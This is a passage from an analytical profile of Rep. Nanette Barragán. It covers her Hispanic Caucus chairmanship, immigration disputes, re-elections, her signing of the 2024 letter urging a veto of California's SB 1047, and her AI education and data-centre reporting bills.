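LegiStorm's *Worst Bosses?* warns that its data cannot show why people leave and that a single year can mislead. An aide who quits for a job in a new administration counts the same as one who leaves because of a bad boss. But LegiStorm considers longer periods more reliable, and Barragán's office ranked near the top for turnover in both 2018 and 2021, which bad luck is unlikely to fully explain. Her office clearly had trouble keeping staff in its first five years, and the anonymous accounts offer a plausible reason. Its absence from the top ten in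 2022 suggests that retention improved, at least for a while.

### Immigration policy under Biden

As chair, Barragán spent much of her time opposing President Joe Biden, a fellow Democrat. In February 2023 he proposed making most migrants ineligible for asylum if they crossed the southern border without first seeking protection in a country on the way or using an approved legal route. The caucus condemned the plan, and Barragán told Semafor that it "moves us closer to ending asylum as we know it".

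The administration argued that it had to discourage dangerous illegal crossings and that it was opening other legal routes. Many Democrats in competitive districts also wanted a tougher policy. The caucus replied that the right to seek asylum should not depend on how a person reaches the country. Biden's rule took effect in May 2023, largely as he had proposed.

Barragán had said that February that "nothing happens on immigration without the Hispanic Caucus," but within a year senators and the White House were negotiating a border deal without it. The deal would have made asylum harder to get and let the government turn many migrants away when crossings were high, in exchange for Republican votes on aid to Ukraine and Israel. In an interview published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, Barragán said nobody had given her a reason for excluding its members, many of whom were immigrants or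 immigrants' children.

Barragán had good grounds to complain, but the negotiators probably left the caucus out because they needed Republican votes and expected it to oppose what Republicans wanted. The deal failed in the Senate in February 2024, mainly because Republicans turned against it after Trump did. Many caucus members had wanted it to fail, but the caucus had little to do with its failure. That June, Biden restricted asylum further by executive order.

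The caucus had more success when it asked Biden for things that did not require legislation. In early 2023 it urged him to appoint a Hispanic member to the Federal Reserve Board, which had never had one. He nominated Adriana Kugler that May, and the Senate confirmed her in September. Others had also pushed for a Hispanic appointee, but Kugler's appointment was the kind of representation that Barragán had promised to pursue.

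Other gains did not last. In 2024 the Biden administration opened the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces to "Dreamers", immigrants who came to the country illegally as children and have temporary protection from deportation. The Trump administration reversed this in 2025. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus also met White House officials in June 2023 to press for student debt relief, according to its *Media Center*. Barragán welcomed the plan Biden announced in April 2024, but his administration withdrew it before it took effect.

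Republicans controlled the House during those two years, so Barragán had little chance of passing an immigration law. The caucus opposed the SAVE Act, a Republican bill that would have required people to show proof of citizenship when registering to vote. The House passed it in July 2024, but it went no further in that Congress.

The caucus also aimed to keep Latino voters loyal to the Democrats, and its members held events around the country to promote Biden's record. In the 2024 election, Trump won 46% of Hispanic voters, up from 32% in 2020, according to exit polls cited in NOTUS's *Former CHC Chair Nanette Barragán*. Barragán blamed poor communication and said people had not felt the benefits of what Democrats had done. Her second explanation is more convincing, since prices had risen sharply and better publicity would not have lowered them. The caucus's 42 members could not have done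 much about such a large national swing.

### Successors, re-elections and the new majority

CHC chairs normally serve one two-year term, and Espaillat succeeded Barragán in January 2025. Some biographies still list her as chair for the 2025–2026 Congress, but her own website correctly lists her as a member. Espaillat lost his Democratic primary in 2026. *Con récord de miembros* (Delgado, 2026) reports that on 1 December the caucus confirmed Darren Soto of Florida as the next chair of its record 55 members.

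Barragán has not had a close race since 2016. In 2018 she won 68.3% of the vote against Aja Brown, the mayor of Compton, who had stopped campaigning in April but stayed on the ballot. In 2020 she won 67.8% against Analilia Joya, another Democrat. She then beat two Republicans, Paul Jones with 72.2% in 2022 and Roger Groh with 71.4% in 2024.

Barragán won again in November 2026, in the first election under the congressional map that California voters had approved a year earlier through Proposition 50. Democrats had designed the map to win Republican seats, and five Republican incumbents lost, leaving their party with four of the state's 52 seats (Miller, 2026, *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*). Barragán did not need much help from the new map, since Kamala Harris had carried CA-44 by 33 points in 2024.

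Barragán has changed her position on aid to Israel. She supported military aid in 2024 but later voted for an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican, to end all aid. She told NOTUS that the amendment was "overbroad" because it also cut humanitarian aid, but that she was listening to her constituents and objected to the Israeli government's conduct of its wars.

Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027, with Jeffries as their choice for speaker. Barragán will then be in the majority on Energy and Commerce for the first time in four years, and senior enough to be a plausible candidate to chair a subcommittee. Jeffries has named Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida to return as a co-chair of Steering and Policy, according to her office's *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES ANNOUNCES WASSERMAN SCHULTZ AS CO-CHAIR OF STEERING & POLICY COMMITTEE* (2026). Members share that job, so her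 return does not mean Barragán will lose it. The new majority will make it easier for Barragán to get hearings and votes on her bills, though they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

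## Positions on artificial intelligence, including the letter against SB 1047

In August 2024, Barragán and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The signers called it "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. The AI bills that Barragán has since backed in Congress deal with education, medicine and data centres.

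### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to make AI developers guard against disasters, though it applied to very few of them. Developers train a model by running huge numbers of calculations so that it learns from data. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It also covered large-scale retraining of such a model at a cost of more than $10 million.

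SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that included testing. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

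Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, on top of any damages. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, and it provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

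### The letter of 15 August 2024

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the letter to Newsom. The other signers were Barragán, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera and Lou Correa, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*.

Gandhi replied to all eight signatories by name in *Setting the Record Straight*, on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill. Lofgren had already made most of the signatories' arguments on her own in a letter of 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Wiener answered her four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

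The eight members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also objected that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet issued the guidance that companies would have to follow, according to a news report reposted by iSideWith. Gandhi said this was wrong because the bill did not make the guidance binding and NIST had published some in July. Gandhi was right that the guidance was not binding, at least in the final bill, which only told developers to "consider" it. Wiener was more careful about the July document and acknowledged that it was a draft.

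The signers' underlying worry did not depend on NIST, though, because a developer would have had to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and experts had no agreed test for that. The dispute was therefore partly about whether a law should wait for agreed safety tests. Wiener argued that legislators who wait for standards to become completely clear will never pass anything. Gandhi added that the bill required only "reasonable care", and that leading companies had already promised the White House that they would do much of this testing voluntarily.

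Wiener and Gandhi made the stronger argument. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" in fields where experts disagree, and the standard can become stricter as tests improve. But under that standard, developers would not have known in advance how much testing was enough.

The signers also complained that the bill focused on "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and did little about misinformation or non-consensual deepfakes. Wiener replied that California usually handles such problems in separate bills, and that about 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature. Newsom later signed 17 of that year's AI bills, including some on deepfakes, so this complaint was weak.

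"Hypothetical" was a fairer criticism, because no AI system had caused mass casualties and the warnings Wiener cited were forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had warned that models might help people make weapons, and a biologist had predicted that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. But a law meant to prevent mass casualties is of little use if legislators wait until some have occurred before passing it.

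The signers objected on economic grounds that SB 1047 created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Gandhi quoted their warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Withholding models was a more realistic danger, and Lofgren had noted in her own letter that Meta was keeping a new model out of Europe because of the rules there. Gandhi doubted that a company would give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid fairly low compliance costs.

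The signers had a stronger argument about open-source models, which anyone can download and change. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control everything that users did with their products. Gandhi answered that anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would become responsible for it, and that the shutdown rule covered only models under the developer's control. The final bill supports both of Gandhi's points, but it still left the original developer responsible for unmodified copies and for some inexpensive changes, such as removing safeguards without retraining. Since a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, a cautious company might have stopped publishing its most powerful ones. Supporters could reasonably answer that this would be a benefit if strangers could easily use those models to cause mass harm.

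The signers also predicted that the bill's computing thresholds "will almost certainly be obsolete" by the time it took effect. The final version would have required a state agency to update them every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, dangerous models could eventually have cost too little for the bill to cover them, which was a good reason to revise the minimum but not to veto the bill.

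Gandhi accused the signers of repeating industry talking points. Their arguments resembled those of Meta and some venture capitalists, but Mozilla, which supports open-source software, and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. The resemblance alone doesn't show that companies influenced Barragán or the other signers.

The other main disagreement was whether states should act before Congress. AI products cross state lines, and a California rule can in effect become a national one, so there is a good case for a single federal law. Wiener and Gandhi answered that Congress wasn't passing one. Members of Congress proposed more than 220 AI bills in 2024 and only four passed, while the states passed more than 130, according to LAist's *Californians would lose AI protections under bill advancing in Congress*. The case for a federal law was also a poor reason for California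 to wait, because SB 1047 would have given way to any conflicting federal law, and Congress could have replaced the state's rules whenever it agreed on better ones.

### The veto and Barragán's silence

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, which differed from the signers', was that the bill regulated models by their size, whether or not people used them in high-risk settings, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Wiener called the veto a setback that left powerful companies with no binding restrictions. Google and many others had also lobbied against the bill, so it is hard to say how much the letter influenced the veto.

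It is also hard to say how closely the letter reflected Barragán's own views, because she does not appear to have commented separately on SB 1047. Members often sign letters because they trust a colleague who knows the subject, and Lofgren's committee had handled AI for years.

On the day the letter went out, Wiener accepted amendments to the bill in an Assembly committee. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, they dropped a planned new agency, removed the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the amended bill should still not pass. Barragán did not sign that letter, so her opinion of the final version is unknown.

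The eight signers had supported some of the bill, including its whistleblower protections. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, asked them to enact those protections federally, MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Barragán's own AI bills have dealt with other subjects.

### The AI moratorium and SB 53

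In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. Supporters argued that differing state rules would burden small companies and help China overtake the United States. Opponents objected that the moratorium would suspend existing protections without federal replacements.

Republicans put the moratorium in a large budget bill, which the Energy and Commerce Committee approved in May by 30 votes to 24, along party lines. The committee had 24 Democrats, so Barragán, who sits on it, must have voted no. The full House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*. Barragán and every other Democrat who voted opposed it. These votes are weak evidence of her view of the moratorium, because the bill also contained tax and healthcare cuts that Democrats would have rejected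 anyway.

On 5 June Doris Matsui, another California Democrat on the committee, led a letter urging the Senate to remove the moratorium. The text of the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *MATSUI LEADS CA COLLEAGUES IN OPPOSING AI MORATORIUM IN RECONCILIATION BILL* (2025) does not list the signers, so it does not show whether Barragán signed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

California passed SB 53 that September, setting basic transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI developers. Anthropic endorsed the law, and Meta called it "a positive step". Barragán does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

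When Republicans considered reviving the moratorium in a defence bill, about 80 Democrats objected in a letter of 26 November (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). They called SB 53 "a common-sense framework". The signers included Khanna and Bera, who had opposed SB 1047, so a member could consistently reject that bill and still defend California's right to pass a different one.

Barragán did not sign the November letter, but that does not mean she disagreed with it. Most House Democrats did not sign. Of the six signers of the 2024 letter who were still in the House, Lofgren, Peters and Correa also did not sign.

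Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill. In December, President Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from the Office of Sen. Mike Moore.

Barragán also does not appear to have taken a position on the main proposals for a national AI law in 2026. One was a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Three Democrats who lead their party's House AI commission rejected it in June, according to the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

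### Training doctors and informing the public

Barragán introduced the Healthcare Education in AI Literacy (HEAL AI) Act on 18 November 2025. It would pay medical schools and teaching hospitals to train students, residents and faculty to use AI. "AI can transform the care that millions of Americans receive," she said in *Rep. Barragán Introduces the HEAL A.I. Act* (Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán, 2025). She also hoped it would narrow gaps in care for poorer and minority communities.

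The bill would authorise $1 million a year for five years, with grants of up to $100,000 a year for each school. At the maximum grant, it could fund ten of the country's more than 150 schools each year, which is closer to a pilot than a national programme. Schools would have to report how they had added AI to their courses and how many people had completed them, but those figures would not show whether the training had made anyone a better doctor.

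In January 2026 Barragán and Obernolte introduced the Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (H.R. 7151). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to run a national campaign about AI's benefits and risks, including people's existing legal rights, how to recognise AI-generated media, and jobs that use AI. Barragán said people "deserve clear, accessible information" about the technology, according to the Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Reps. Barragán, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Public Understanding and Trust* (2026).

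Obernolte had supported the AI moratorium, but the awareness bill did not require him and Barragán to agree about state laws, because it would place no duties on AI companies. The lack of duties makes the bill easier to pass but limits what it can achieve. Advice on spotting deepfakes goes out of date as the fakes improve, and people can't always avoid a risk they know about.

### Data centres

Barragán has backed firmer rules for the data centres that run AI. This continues her earlier work on pollution from ports and refineries. On 8 June 2026 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) with her. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Senate version the next day.

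The bill would apply to AI data centres with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. Connected facilities would count as one, so a company could not avoid the requirements by splitting a large site into smaller ones. Operators would report their energy use, water use and pollution to the EPA every year. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information.

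If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first ask it to comply. After six months, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the size of the facility and the length of the delay, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill sets no dollar amount and authorises no extra money for the EPA. An EPA with little interest in enforcement could keep the penalties too small to matter to a large technology company.

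Markey's 2024 version was much weaker. It directed NIST to create a voluntary reporting system for companies, with no size threshold and no penalties. The new bill would also give the EPA one year, instead of two, to study AI's environmental effects.

The argument for compulsory reports is that operators with the most to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen said developers use non-disclosure agreements to keep details secret, which makes it hard for communities to judge a proposed site (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). Reporting would cost companies some money, but they already need to track much of their electricity and water use to run a large site.

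Under H.R. 9183, NIST would bring experts together to develop standards for measuring environmental effects, and companies would then use those standards in their reports. Barragán was therefore willing to back a law before every measurement standard existed, which is relevant to the dispute over SB 1047. However, measuring water use is far easier than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

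She has also tried to keep data centres from raising what households pay for power. In October 2025 she and 19 other House Democrats asked the industry's trade group how it would divide the costs of serving them. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Barragán called it "a first step" and said Congress also had to address health, the environment and labour standards. Her caution was reasonable, because regulators could consider such a rule and reject it. Senate Democrats later blocked the bill.

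On 1 December 2026 Barragán argued for H.R. 9183 in a keynote speech at a Washington conference on broadband and AI. "For community input to mean something, people need clear information," she said (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*). Businesses near a data centre in Vernon, an industrial city that will join CA-44 in January 2027, had noticed higher electricity bills and wondered whether the data centre was the cause.

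Another weakness of the bill is that its 50-megawatt threshold could exclude a data centre under construction in Vernon, which has secured 49.5 megawatts of power. The operator would not have to report anything unless the centre's peak load or rated capacity turns out to be higher, or it forms part of a larger connected site. A lower threshold would cover more of the places Barragán is worried about, but would also mean more paperwork for smaller operators.

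Her other example was a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that ran dozens of gas turbines for months without air permits, near a neighbourhood where asthma was already a problem. Saxena cites a Reuters analysis that found above-average asthma rates in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of turbines used by the AI company xAI. This suggests that the people breathing the exhaust were already in poorer health than most, though it does not show that the turbines caused the asthma.

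Barragán argued that access to AI also depends on affordable internet service. She called for a permanent replacement for the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy that ran out of money in 2024, and for protecting Lifeline, which helps low-income households pay for phone and internet service.

She also said House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI. Select committees usually investigate a subject and cannot send bills to the full House. H.R. 9183 will expire with this Congress in January, and a new version would still have to go through the standing committees, including Energy and Commerce.
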